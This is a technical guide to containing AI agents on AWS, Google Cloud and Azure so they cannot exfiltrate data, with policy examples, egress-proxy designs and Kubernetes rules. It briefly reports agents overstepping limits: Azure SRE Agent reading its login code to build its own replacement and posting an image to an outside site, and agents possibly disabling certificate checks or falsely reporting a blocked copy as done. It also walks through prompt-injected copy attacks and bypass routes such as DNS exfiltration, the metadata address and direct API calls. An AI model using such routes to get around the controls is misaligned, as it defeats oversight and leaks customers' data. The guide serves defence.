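The list of actions covers the browser and the code interpreter, two built-in tools that run separately from the main runtime. It also includes updates, because otherwise someone could create a runtime in an approved subnet and later move it out. The SCP applies only to new requests, so the lender still has to find and move any runtimes already outside the approved subnets.

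AgentCore also offers a harness, a managed version of the software that runs an agent's loop. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore*, creating a harness requires permission to create a runtime, so this SCP affects harnesses too. The lender should test whether a harness request includes the subnet key. If it doesn't, the `Null` statement will block every new harness.

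Agents can also create other kinds of compute. Lambda, which runs short pieces of code on demand, uses a network that AWS owns unless the customer chooses a VPC. AWS provides similar condition keys for requiring a VPC, and that requirement should also apply to any agent that can deploy Lambda functions.

### Rules that apply only to agents

An SCP on an account applies to people as well as agents. That works for a ban on outside uploads, but a lender might want to let an engineer do something its agents may not. If the agents have their own roles, a condition in the SCP can limit a deny to those roles.

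AWS now marks API calls that arrive through its managed servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, so that a policy can treat an agent's call differently from a developer's. A call that the agent makes directly from a command line does not pass through those servers, so a deny rule that depends on the mark would not block it. A later section covers AgentCore's separate policies for individual tool calls.

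In December 2026 AWS also previewed a system that gives each agent its own short-lived identity. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that it supports AgentCore's runtime and gateway, and that some of its credentials last at most an hour. Short-lived credentials should be less useful to a thief, but they don't narrow an agent's permissions. KBY Technologies (2026) points out in *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* that an agent running under a broad role can still reach everything that role can. AWS advises designers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

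### What these policies do not reach

The most serious gap is the management account, which is used to manage the organisation, because neither SCPs nor RCPs restrict it. The simplest remedy is to run no agents or other workloads there.

Service-linked roles are also exempt. AWS services use these roles to work in a customer's account, and blocking them could break the service. SCPs do not apply to services acting under their own identities either, but RCPs do.

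RCPs cover only some services. AWS listed 62 in the documentation for its European cloud in October 2026, compared with 25 in its general guide in July. The longer list includes S3, the DynamoDB database and the Secrets Manager store for passwords and keys, but not Bedrock, AgentCore, Lambda or the RDS database service. For AgentCore, customers can instead attach a resource policy to each runtime, gateway or memory store. This takes more work and is easier to undo, since whoever administers the resource can usually change its policy.

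Some services do not use IAM to control access to the data they hold. A program can query a database in RDS over the network with the database's own login, and no SCP or RCP applies to that query. The lender has to control such queries with network rules and database permissions.

The earlier SCP also doesn't stop an agent from sharing the company's resources with outside accounts. If an agent shares a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a disk or database, `aws:ResourceOrgID` matches the company's own organisation because the company owns the snapshot, even though the recipient is outside the organisation. AWS recommends denying the sharing actions themselves, with an exception for a privileged role if the company needs one. The same problem affects machine images, log subscriptions and rules that forward events to other accounts.

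According to AWS's whitepaper, an endpoint handles only requests to its own region, so an upload from Virginia to a bucket in Oregon would bypass the endpoint's policy. The company can block requests to other regions at a proxy or route them through an endpoint in the destination region. The SCP on uploads still applies in either case.

There are also limits on the size and number of policies:

| Limit | SCPs | RCPs |
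|---|---|---|
| Characters in one policy | 10,240 | 5,120 |
| Policies attached directly to the organisation's root, one organisational unit or one account | 10 | 5, including RCPFullAWSAccess |
| Policies in one organisation | 10,000 | 2,000 |

AWS publishes the size limits for policies and how many an organisation can have. In May, AWS (2026) announced that it had doubled the maximum size of an SCP and the number a company can attach at a single attachment point. Classmethod's *AWS Organizations' RCP Quota Has Doubled, So I Checked the 2,000 Limit* (2026) gives the attachment limit for RCPs.

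These limits mainly affect long lists of exceptions. An account number takes 15 characters with its quotation marks and comma, so an SCP can hold at most 682 of them and an RCP 341, and fewer once the rest of the policy is included. Lists of approved subnets can also use up space, because separate networks have different subnet identifiers. An organisation with many networks may need a different SCP for each organisational unit.

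### How many organisations use these policies

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November, examined thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. It found that 55% had some kind of AWS data perimeter, up from 40% in 2025. Most relied on policies attached to individual resources:

| Where the perimeter rule sits | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 bucket policy | 33% | 47% |
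| Endpoint policy | 13% | 19% |
| SCP | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| RCP | 0.1% | 0.4% |

An organisation can appear in several rows, so the figures do not add up to 55%.

Few organisations put perimeter rules in SCPs on either of the two ways Datadog describes the denominator. The main text gives the bucket figure as a share of all organisations with at least one S3 bucket, VPC endpoint, SCP or RCP. If the SCP figure uses the same denominator, about 23 in every 1,000 such organisations have a perimeter rule in an SCP. The methodology refers to organisations with "at least one such" policy or resource, which could mean that each row has its own denominator. The SCP figure would then be 2.3% of organisations that have SCPs. If half of the 1,000 had SCPs, about 12 would have a perimeter rule in one.

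The 55% also overstates how many organisations have a working perimeter. Datadog counted a policy if any statement in it contained one of the listed condition keys. A single bucket that accepts requests only from an office's internet address would qualify, even if the organisation had none of the other five rules. The customers of a monitoring company may also be more careful about security than most organisations, which would raise the figures further.

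For exfiltration, the low figure for SCPs matters more than the high figure for bucket policies. A bucket policy can stop a thief on an unexpected network from reading files, but it can't stop the company's own agent from reading a file legitimately and writing it to an outside bucket. Blocking that write requires an SCP or an endpoint policy. Endpoint policies are more common, but Datadog's count doesn't distinguish those that check the destination from those that check only the caller.

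Datadog also found that 14% of organisations ran virtual machines in their management account, up from 9% a year earlier. An SCP would not restrict an agent on one of those machines if the agent used a role from that account. Datadog recommends handing administrative tasks to member accounts so that nobody needs to run workloads in the management account.

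## The same rules on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

Google Cloud and Azure can both stop production data from reaching an outside account, but neither has an exact equivalent of AWS's policies. Google's main tool is the service perimeter, a boundary that administrators draw around projects with VPC Service Controls. Azure divides the work among several products and relies more on the network where the agent runs.

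### How a Google Cloud perimeter decides a request

A perimeter lists the projects or networks inside it and the services it restricts, such as BigQuery or Cloud Storage, Google's file store. According to Google Cloud's *Service perimeter details and configuration*, a request to a restricted service cannot cross the boundary unless a rule allows it. This is deny by default, but only for the listed services. In a Google training exercise, a transfer from an outside Cloud Storage bucket into BigQuery worked while the perimeter restricted only the transfer service, but failed once the perimeter also restricted Cloud Storage.

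Administrators can open the boundary in three ways:

- An access level admits callers from outside by internet address, region, identity or device.
- An ingress rule also admits callers from outside, but can limit them to particular services, operations and projects.
- An egress rule lets a request involve resources outside the perimeter.

Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* defines the two directions by who sends the request, regardless of which way the data moves:

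| Caller | Resources in the request | What the request needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Inside | Ingress rule or access level |
| Inside | Outside | Egress rule |
| Inside | Some inside, some outside | Egress rule |
| Outside | Some inside, some outside | Ingress rule and egress rule |

An outsider who downloads a production file is therefore making an ingress request, even though the data is leaving. To block the flow from production to the outside (P to O), the lender has to review its ingress rules and access levels as well as its egress rules.

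A request needs to satisfy only one rule for each direction, ingress or egress, so a broad rule undoes the limits in a narrow one. Two settings can make a rule broader than it looks. `ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT` admits service accounts (identities for software) from any organisation. The list of approved sources in an egress rule has no effect unless the administrator turns on `sourceRestriction`.

### Perimeters that exchange data

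A project can belong to only one perimeter. If the lender puts production and the crown jewels in separate perimeters, each perimeter has to allow any request between them. For a client in perimeter A to copy files in both directions between A and B, A needs an egress rule, and B needs an ingress rule and an egress rule. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot common issues* explains that an access level is not enough, because a request from a project in another perimeter fails even if it matches one. A perimeter bridge also works, but it opens every service in the connected projects.

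Google Cloud's *Secure data exchange with ingress and egress rules* gives an example with health records. One perimeter holds the identifiable records and another holds anonymised copies. The first perimeter can send files to the second, which can send files to a partner organisation, but no rule connects the first directly to the partner.

However, the perimeters cannot check whether a file is anonymous. If an agent writes an identifiable record to the second perimeter by mistake, the rules allow that record to reach the partner. The sample rules also accept any identity. The company could restrict them to the program that anonymises the records, but it would still have to trust that program.

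Inside a perimeter, a virtual machine in one project can reach services in another, including services the perimeter does not restrict. Google Cloud's *VPC accessible services* describes a setting that limits this access to a chosen list of services. Someone who stole a machine's credentials could then reach Cloud Storage, for example, but not the Bigtable database. The setting applies to traffic from the company's own networks to Google's APIs, but not to traffic between Google services or from some networks that Google manages, so a company should check whether it covers a hosted agent.

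### Following a BigQuery copy

Suppose a hidden instruction tells the lender's loan-analysis agent to copy a BigQuery table to an outsider's project. As in the earlier BigQuery example, IAM allows the request because the agent has permission at both ends, and the firewall allows it because the agent is contacting an approved service. VPC Service Controls blocks the copy because the table is inside the perimeter, the destination is outside, and no egress rule allows the transfer.

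Google's training exercise includes almost the same case, but copies a whole dataset instead of a table. The command that requested the copy succeeded and created a transfer configuration, but the copy itself failed. The source project's log recorded an egress violation with both project numbers and the refused operation, a read of table data. An agent that checked only the command's result could report that the copy had worked, and an investigator who looked only at the command might conclude that data had leaked.

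The next step in the exercise was to add an egress rule for the identity that had run the command, and the copy then succeeded. A similar exception for the lender's agent would allow any later injected instruction to copy data out the same way, unless the exception also limited the destination and the operations.

### Principal Access Boundaries and Organization Policy

A Principal Access Boundary attaches to identities and lists the resources they are eligible to use, but grants no permissions. If the lender's boundary lists only its own organisation, an agent cannot write to an outsider's project even if the outsider grants it access. Such a boundary is Google's nearest equivalent to the SCP on uploads. The lender could also give its production agents a boundary that leaves out development projects.

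Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* explains that a boundary can apply to agent identities without restricting people. If Google can't evaluate a boundary because of an error, it refuses the request.

Boundaries add together, however, so an agent with a narrow boundary and a broad one can use everything on either list. An agent that has no boundary, or loses its last one, is eligible to use any resource in Google Cloud.

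Which permissions a boundary blocks also depends on its version. Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* lists BigQuery tables and jobs under version 2 and adds BigQuery's transfer permissions in version 4. Two of those transfer permissions appear in the log from the failed copy. The default and `latest` both give version 3, so a company that wants a second barrier against dataset copies would need to choose version 4 explicitly.

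The boundary doesn't restrict an outsider's credential, because the company can't attach a policy to an identity it doesn't own. A perimeter can still stop someone on a company network inside it from using that credential to write to an outside project.

Organization Policy limits how teams configure resources. For instance, it can stop them from making storage buckets public or granting access to people outside approved domains. It does not check later requests to copy data. Bhangale presents it as a layer alongside IAM and the perimeter. Since March 2025, companies have also been able to use custom organisation policies to restrict how administrators configure perimeters, according to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes*.

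### The June 2026 additions for agents

Google announced three additions for agents on 26 June 2026. The first allows ingress and egress rules to name agent identities, which became generally available three days later. A rule can name one agent, agents that share an attribute, or every agent in a trust domain, which is a group of identities that Google manages together. Google Cloud gives `principal://TRUST_DOMAIN/AGENT_UNIQUE_IDENTIFIER` as the format for a single agent. The lender could use it in this egress rule:

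```yaml
- egressFrom:
    identities:
    - principal://TRUST_DOMAIN/AGENT_UNIQUE_IDENTIFIER
  egressTo:
    resources:
    - projects/999
    operations:
    - serviceName: storage.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: google.storage.objects.get
```

The rule lets one agent read files in outside project 999 but not upload files there, because the `method` line leaves out uploads. A sample rule in Google Cloud's *Control MCP use in a VPC Service Controls perimeter* allows a named agent every Cloud Storage operation in an outside project, so the agent could send files there if it had the necessary permissions.

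According to Bhangale, a company can immediately revoke a compromised agent's access at the perimeter. But deleting the agent's rule does not block it if another rule accepts any identity. The agent can also still use resources inside the perimeter until the company removes its other permissions.

The second addition lets rules depend on how an agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bhangale names three attributes: `mcp.toolName`, `mcp.method` and `mcp.tool.isReadOnly`. A company could use these to let an agent read from Google Workspace but not send email.

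Google Cloud's MCP guide gives a different list of attributes: `mcp.is_mcp`, which identifies MCP calls, `mcp.tool.is_read_only` and the agent's client ID. It documents no attribute for the tool's name or method. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* documents a tool-name condition, but for IAM deny policies. A company that needs to block one tool by name should start with a deny policy and test any perimeter rule that uses the attribute names in the announcement.

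The MCP conditions also apply only to Google Cloud's own MCP servers, not to servers that the lender or another supplier runs. One of the guide's sample rules blocks MCP calls but allows other API calls, so an agent with suitable credentials could call the API directly without breaking the rule. A read-only condition stops a tool from changing data, but the agent can still pass on what it has read.

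The third addition protects the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for building and hosting agents. When an administrator adds the platform to a perimeter's restricted services, Google blocks access to it from the public internet. Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls and Private Service Connect with sandboxes* notes that callers who meet the conditions of an access level can still reach it.

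That block applies to incoming requests, but a perimeter also limits what a hosted agent can send out. Google Cloud's *Using Private Service Connect interface with Agent Runtime* says that placing the project in a perimeter removes the agent's default internet access. To restore it, the company must route the agent's traffic through its own network, and Google recommends using a proxy for this.

Bhangale claims that VPC Service Controls would stop an agent from sending data to an external webhook, an address that accepts automated messages. The claim holds for an agent in Google's runtime with no internet route. An agent on an ordinary virtual machine may still have such a route, and perimeter rules govern only Google Cloud services, so that agent also needs a firewall or an egress proxy.

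A perimeter protects a sandbox, where an agent runs untrusted code or a browser, only if the sandbox was created after its project joined the perimeter. Google also does not provide request and response logs for protected sandboxes, which could make an incident harder to investigate.

### Azure's Network Security Perimeter

Azure's closest equivalent is Network Security Perimeter. It groups managed services, such as storage accounts and Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and controls their traffic over public networks. Services in the same perimeter can communicate with each other, but in enforced mode other public traffic needs an access rule. The default is a more permissive transition mode, so creating a perimeter does not by itself block anything.

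Inbound rules can allow traffic from internet addresses or Azure subscriptions. Outbound rules list the domains that a member may contact. Unlike Google's rules, neither kind can specify an individual agent or operation.

Network Security Perimeter is generally available in all of Azure's public regions, but its coverage varies by service:

| Status | Services |
|---|---|
| Generally available | Storage, Key Vault, Azure Monitor, AI Search, Event Hubs, Service Bus, Microsoft Foundry |
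| Public preview | SQL Database, Cosmos DB, Azure OpenAI |

Microsoft advises against using the previews in production. This gap matters because many companies keep customer records in SQL Database or Cosmos DB. They can still protect those services with private endpoints and the databases' own firewalls.

A perimeter also controls only its members' traffic. Suppose an agent on a virtual machine reads a file from the lender's storage account through a private endpoint, then uploads it to an outsider's account. The perimeter permits the read because private-endpoint traffic needs no access rule. It does not apply to the upload, because neither the virtual machine nor the outsider's account is a member. A Google perimeter that included the machine's network would block the equivalent upload to an outside project.

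A direct copy between two storage accounts is different because one account is a member of the perimeter. Based on Microsoft's description, the perimeter should block that copy unless an access rule allows it. The lender should test this, including when the agent starts the copy over a private endpoint.

Compatibility problems may also keep some resources out of a perimeter. Azure Backup does not support storage accounts in a perimeter, and Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring service, does not support log workspaces in one. Requests between members cannot use shared access signatures, tokens that give their holder access to stored data. Blocking these tokens reduces the harm if one leaks but can break older applications.

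Azure perimeters can exchange data through perimeter links. Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters* describes links between whole perimeters or selected profiles, which are groups of resources with the same rules. A link can be used, for example, to send logs to a workspace in another perimeter. The feature was in public preview when the piece was written.

### Other Azure controls

Azure Policy can refuse a request to create or change a resource if the configuration breaks a rule. For example, this policy refuses a storage account that is open to the public network:

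```json
{
  "if": {
    "allOf": [
      {
        "field": "type",
        "equals": "Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts"
      },
      {
        "field": "Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/publicNetworkAccess",
        "notIn": ["Disabled", "SecuredByPerimeter"]
      }
    ]
  },
  "then": { "effect": "deny" }
}
```

`Disabled` blocks ordinary public access. According to Microsoft, `SecuredByPerimeter` keeps new accounts closed even before an administrator adds them to a perimeter. If the lender assigns the policy to a management group, a team that controls only one subscription cannot remove it.

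Like Google's Organization Policy, an Azure deny policy protects the configuration that other controls depend on. It doesn't check each file that an agent reads or uploads. It also doesn't correct existing accounts that violate it, although Azure marks them as non-compliant. Another useful deny policy blocks storage accounts that allow automatic replication to a different tenant (an organisation's own directory of identities in Microsoft Entra).

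Azure private endpoints, which Microsoft lists as generally available, give a company's network a private address for a managed service. Each endpoint normally connects to a single resource, such as the lender's own storage account, whereas an AWS endpoint for S3 connects to the whole service and needs a policy to exclude outsiders' buckets. The Azure endpoint protects against exfiltration only if the agent has no other route out. The lender should also use Azure Policy to stop its teams and agents from creating private endpoints to outsiders' resources.

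Tenant restrictions limit which other organisations' tenants someone can sign in to from the company's networks or devices. They can block an outsider's account much as an AWS endpoint policy on trusted identities does. But a storage key or shared access signature works without an Entra sign-in, so the lender still needs network rules for those. It should also test the restrictions with the credentials its agents use, because sign-ins by people and by software can behave differently.

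Azure Machine Learning and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI applications, can also place workloads in a network that Microsoft manages. One outbound setting allows general internet access, while a stricter setting, which the lender needs for its rule on production data, allows only approved destinations. The lender should approve particular storage accounts rather than the whole Azure Storage service, which includes accounts that outsiders own. Foundry's support depends on the type of project, so the lender has to confirm that the setting covers its agents.

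### One rule on three clouds

The table below applies the rule "no copying from production to any outside account" to all three clouds. It covers copies that stay on one provider's cloud.

| Part of the rule | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as outside | Any account outside the organisation, if the SCP uses `aws:ResourceOrgID` | Any project outside the perimeter, including the company's own | Any resource outside the perimeter, including the company's own | **No** |
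| The company's agent uploads from its runtime | SCP denies the upload | Perimeter has no egress rule for it; a Principal Access Boundary adds a second barrier | Network rules block the route; Network Security Perimeter does not apply | **No** |
| The agent requests a direct copy between accounts | SCP denies the write | Perimeter has no egress rule for it | Network Security Perimeter has no access rule for it | **Partly**: Azure covers fewer services |
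| Code in the runtime uses an outsider's credential | Endpoint policy denies it, if no other route exists | Perimeter includes the runtime's network and has no egress rule for it | Tenant restrictions block sign-ins; network rules block keys and tokens | **Partly** |
| An outsider reads production data | RCP denies the read | No ingress rule or access level admits the caller | No inbound access rule admits the caller | **Partly**: covered services differ |
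| Someone shares or exposes a resource | SCP denies the sharing action | Organization Policy refuses the setting | Azure Policy refuses the setting | **Partly**: each cloud needs its own list |
| New production resources | A new account inherits the SCP from its place in the organisation | Administrators add each new project to the perimeter | Administrators add each new resource to the perimeter | **No** |

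The difference in the first row can surprise a company that moves a design between clouds. A Google perimeter around production also blocks copies to development unless a rule allows them, whereas blocking those copies on AWS requires the separate SCP and RCP described earlier.

On Azure, the largest difference is in how the company controls uploads by the agent itself. An enforced Network Security Perimeter cannot replace an SCP on its own. The company also has to show that the agent's runtime cannot reach outsiders' accounts. If a different team manages the network, both teams need to know that the rule depends on it.

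Copying data from one cloud to another needs a separate control. If an agent on AWS reads a loan file and uploads it to Google Cloud, the SCP does not apply to the upload because the agent is calling Google's API. The sender's egress proxy has to allow or block the upload, and allowing the Google Cloud Storage domain would open access to outsiders' buckets as well as the company's. To block outsiders' buckets, the proxy can add Google's `X-Goog-Allowed-Resources` request header, which can restrict requests to approved organisations.

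BigQuery Omni queries data held on other clouds, and Google's egress rules can specify which Amazon S3 buckets or Azure storage containers it may access. These rules do not control an agent that uploads data to either cloud by another route.

Exceptions also need a separate review on each cloud. If the lender allows one agent to send monthly reports to a partner, its Google rule can specify the agent, the upload operation and the partner's project. An outbound rule on an Azure perimeter can specify only the partner's domain, so it may open that destination to other users of the same service. The lender could put the reporting job in a separate perimeter and give the job access only to finished reports.

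## Limiting what an agent's runtime can reach over the network

The cloud policies described so far control only calls to a provider's own services. They would not have checked the request when Azure SRE Agent posted an image to a free text-recognition website. To stop that kind of upload, an organisation has to control the runtime's outbound network traffic, usually with an egress allowlist enforced by a firewall, an egress proxy or both.

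### One request, from code to destination

Suppose the lender's coding agent runs a script that downloads a page of documentation. The script first uses a Domain Name System (DNS) resolver to look up the site's numerical address. The network's routing table then determines where the traffic goes. A firewall and a proxy may check the request before it reaches the site.

| Stage | Information available | What it can refuse |
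|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The site's name | Names that are not on the allowlist |
| Routing | The destination's address | Any address without a route |
| Firewall | Addresses, ports and often the site's name | Connections to unapproved addresses, ports or names |
| Proxy | The site's name and, if the proxy decrypts traffic, the path, method, headers and content | Particular operations or accounts at an approved site |
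| Destination | The whole request | Whatever its owner doesn't want |

The last row gives the lender no protection if the destination belongs to an outsider who wants the data.

These checks also work only if the agent can't bypass them. Many developers begin by setting environment variables that direct programs to a proxy. Programs can ignore those variables and connect directly, as simedw, an engineer at the AI company V7, points out in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*. A container network with no route to the internet is stronger, but it may still give the agent access to a DNS resolver or to other services on the host machine. Rules written for IPv4, the older internet addressing system, don't cover IPv6.

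In simedw's production system, each agent run has its own firewall rules, which allow new connections only to the proxy's address and port and drop everything else, including DNS queries. The environment variables remain, but only to help ordinary programs find the proxy. Each run also has a short-lived token that identifies the domains and models it may use, so runs with different allowlists can share one proxy.

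Large organisations often put the main firewall outside the agent's own network. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* describes a design where many company networks send their internet traffic through one central firewall. Agent traffic takes the same route as traffic from every other workload, and a team can add a network without building another firewall.

### Filtering by address, name or content

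The simplest filter checks the destination's IP address. This works well for a database with a fixed address, but badly for large public services. GitHub, PyPI and npm use large ranges of addresses that change often, according to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*. Someone has to keep the list of allowed addresses current, because an outdated list stops the agent from working.

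Filtering by domain name avoids most of that maintenance. Blaxel's *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* explains that most of these filters read the site's name from the start of an encrypted connection, where it is normally in plain text. Others look up the IP addresses of the allowed names and permit those, which can also allow traffic to unrelated sites on the same servers. Neither method can distinguish the lender's account at an approved site from an outsider's.

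Full inspection can make that distinction because the proxy decrypts each request, checks it, encrypts it again and sends it on. Every program in the runtime must trust the proxy's certificate. simedw sets five variables because different programming languages look for certificates in different places. If the lender misses one, some programs will fail, and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks, which it can then also do in the code it writes. Some programs accept only a particular certificate and will reject the proxy's even if all the variables are set. The proxy can also read every password and customer record that passes through it, so the lender has to protect it as a high-value system.

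Microsoft's *Control egress*, which covers sandboxes on Azure, describes three levels of traffic inspection, `Full`, `Partial` and `None`, and only `Full` enforces a default deny. `Partial` does not support deny rules, so a team that switched to it to fix a certificate error would also remove its allowlist.

### DNS and the metadata address

A domain name lookup can carry data out even if the runtime never connects to the site. A program can put information into the name it looks up, and the query may then reach a server that an outsider runs. Each query holds little data, but an agent can send many.

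A central firewall may never receive an agent's DNS queries. AWS explains that lookups through its standard resolver do not follow the route that the firewall inspects. Limiting those lookups to approved names requires a separate product, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. That product would miss queries that a program could send directly to another resolver, so the central firewall has to block them.

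AgentCore, AWS's own service for running agents, had this gap. BeyondTrust, a security company, showed that code in the "sandbox" mode of AgentCore's code interpreter could send data out through DNS. AWS at first called the behaviour intended and changed its documentation instead of fixing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. BeyondTrust reported in April 2026 that AWS had closed the route.

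simedw removes DNS from the sandbox completely. The proxy looks up each approved name itself, rejects the request if the answer is a private or local address, and keeps the connection fixed to the address it checked. This prevents an approved name from leading to an internal system.

The local address 169.254.169.254 needs particular care. Virtual machines on the major clouds can query it for information about their own setup, and the reply can include temporary credentials for the machine's cloud identity. The provider answers from within its own infrastructure, so the request does not cross the company's central firewall and has to be blocked on the machine or at the sandbox's boundary. Giving the machine an identity with almost no permissions helps limit the damage if the block fails.

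### A Kubernetes version

Many companies run agents on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. Its design denies all traffic into and out of the agent's pods except traffic to DNS, the gateway that checks the agent's tool calls, and the endpoint where its model runs.

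A standard policy can supply the default deny:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

The empty `podSelector` covers every pod in the `agents` namespace, which is a named section of the cluster. Standard policies can't filter by domain name, so the exceptions use Cilium, a widely used networking add-on:

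```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  namespace: agents
  name: lender-agent-exits
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      role: lender-agent
  egress:
  # The model endpoint
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-east-1.amazonaws.com
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: "443"
  # The agent gateway
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
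        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: lender-gateway
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: "8080"
  # DNS, for those two names only
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        k8s-app: kube-dns
        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - protocol: ANY
        port: "53"
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-east-1.amazonaws.com
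        - matchName: gateway.lender-gateway.svc.cluster.local
```

The version above allows DNS lookups for only the two names the agent needs, whereas Podala Narasimha's version allows lookups for any name, which leaves DNS open as a route for exfiltration. Kubernetes often tries a name with local endings added before it tries the name alone. The version above refuses those first lookups, so the lender should test that programs can still resolve the two allowed names.

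The agent cannot reach the Kubernetes API server, which controls the cluster. To restart a service, it must send a request to a tool server behind the gateway, and that server holds the credentials. Sandboxes for generated code run in a separate namespace, normally with no outside access.

Kubernetes combines all the allow rules that apply to a pod, so a team that can create policies in the `agents` namespace could open another destination without changing the default deny. These rules are a guardrail only if a central platform team is the only one that can add or change them.

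Support for domain-name rules varies by provider. On Microsoft's Kubernetes service, they require a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Google's version handles at most 50 addresses for each name. Podala Narasimha reports that Amazon's standard network plugin does not support domain-name rules, so a company using Amazon's cloud needs Cilium or a proxy. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements of attacks stopped or speed lost.

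### A healthcare fleet with a list for each role

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company and gives each role its own allowlist:

| Role | Allowed destinations |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Anthropic's API, GitHub's API and the project tracker Linear |
| Operations | Anthropic's API, Slack and Telegram |
| Security audit | Anthropic's API, the fleet's own machines and Google Cloud's metadata address |

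Separate lists limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. A research agent, for example, could not post to Telegram. The audit agent's list is riskier because it includes the metadata address, which can supply credentials, and the agent can already log in to all nine machines.

According to the paper's summary, the company deployed this architecture, and the paper reports 90 days of results. However, the paper's comparison of the fleet's stages lists the allowlists as part of a planned move to Kubernetes. The newest machines in use had DNS filtering and a log of outbound connections. The 90-day period also conflicts with the paper's dates, because the first machine image is from 3 February 2026 and the paper is from March, at most 56 days later.

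Maiti reports a security audit on 11 March in which an audit agent found four serious problems, including twelve keys exposed in one agent's settings, and fixed them the same day. Six of the nine machines had no significant problems. These results concern stored credentials and file permissions. Maiti doesn't report how many outbound requests the allowlists blocked, or any test of whether legitimate work still succeeded.

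The paper also says the architecture directly addresses nine of eleven attack patterns from earlier research. That figure comes from matching defences to attacks in theory, without testing them. The paper's list supports a count of eight, because one of the eleven patterns is helpful behaviour that needs no defence.

The design seems to need more work before anyone copies it. The fleet gets its model through AWS Bedrock, but none of the allowlists includes Bedrock. The design also puts the proxy that holds credentials in the same pod as the agent. Kubernetes network policies apply to a whole pod, so the agent could contact GitHub directly and skip the proxy's checks. If the proxy ran in its own pod, the lender could make it the agent's only route out.

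### How Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent

The early version of Azure SRE Agent ran its controlling software, credentials and generated code on one machine, which let the agent read the login code and build its own replacement. Microsoft's redesign keeps the reasoning and control software in a trusted runtime and runs generated code and tools in a separate microVM for each agent. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. Containers share the host's kernel, so code in any container could escape through a kernel flaw.

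Inside the microVM, the agent can install packages and start programs freely. Outbound traffic has to pass a default-deny boundary that the agent can't change. Tools still need to log in to services such as GitHub, however, and a credential inside the microVM would be available to everything running there. Microsoft therefore uses a proxy to keep credentials out. If the agent pushes code to a repository, the process works like this:

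1. Git, the program that sends the code, asks for a credential in the normal way.
2. It receives a handle, a stand-in that has no value anywhere except at the proxy.
3. Git sends its request to the proxy with the handle attached.
4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this repository and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
5. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.
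6. The handle stops working when the request ends.

A stolen handle is therefore of little use, and the agent can't use its own handle to push to another repository on the same site. Existing tools work without changes.

The handles do not protect secrets that appear in ordinary data. In one investigation, the agent found a customer's credential in a code repository and repeated it in its report. It also stored the credential in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model.

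Microsoft's documents differ on how the design handles credentials. Its *Security overview*, from June 2026, says that a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process and that tool code never handles tokens. The August account says that real credentials never enter the microVM. The August design is safer, and customers who rely on it should confirm that it applies to their version. Microsoft has also found ways around its own controls. For example, it had blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still perform it through another. Microsoft has published no figures on how often the new design stops unwanted transfers.

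### Settings that cover only some of the traffic

Customers also have to choose one of the three network modes listed in Microsoft's *Network Controls*. `Unrestricted`, the default, lets the agent reach any internet address, `Limited` applies an allowlist, and `Azure VNet` sends traffic through the customer's own virtual network. The default is hard to reconcile with the default-deny design in the August account, so customers should choose one of the other modes and test it.

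The virtual-network mode became generally available in August 2026, as Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) announced. It sounds comprehensive, and the June preview page said that it routed all outbound traffic through the customer's network. The same page listed an exception for connectors, which link the agent to outside services. The current routes are:

| Traffic | Route | Does the customer's firewall apply? |
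|---|---|---|
| Commands and code in the sandbox | Customer's network by default | Yes |
| Package registries, code repositories and remote tool servers | Customer's network or Microsoft's, depending on a setting | Only on the customer's network |
| Connectors | Public internet | **No** |
| Model, control software and telemetry | Microsoft's network | **No** |

The gap exists because two parts of the product make outbound calls and the virtual network covers only one of them, the sandbox. Microsoft's *Network Requirements* explains that the sandbox runs terminal commands and generated code, while the main runtime handles several built-in tools and web-based connectors. If the lender connected such an agent to an outside ticketing system, the lender's firewall could block a command that uploaded a file but would not inspect a ticket containing the same data. The lender would have to limit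 what the connector can do or leave it out.

In virtual-network mode, adding a site to the *Additional hosts* setting sends its traffic over Microsoft's network, where the customer's firewall does not apply. The lender can use Azure Policy to stop staff from opening these routes. Microsoft warns that its network audit does not include every connector or DNS event, so an empty list of blocked requests doesn't prove that no data left.

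### When an allowed destination receives the data

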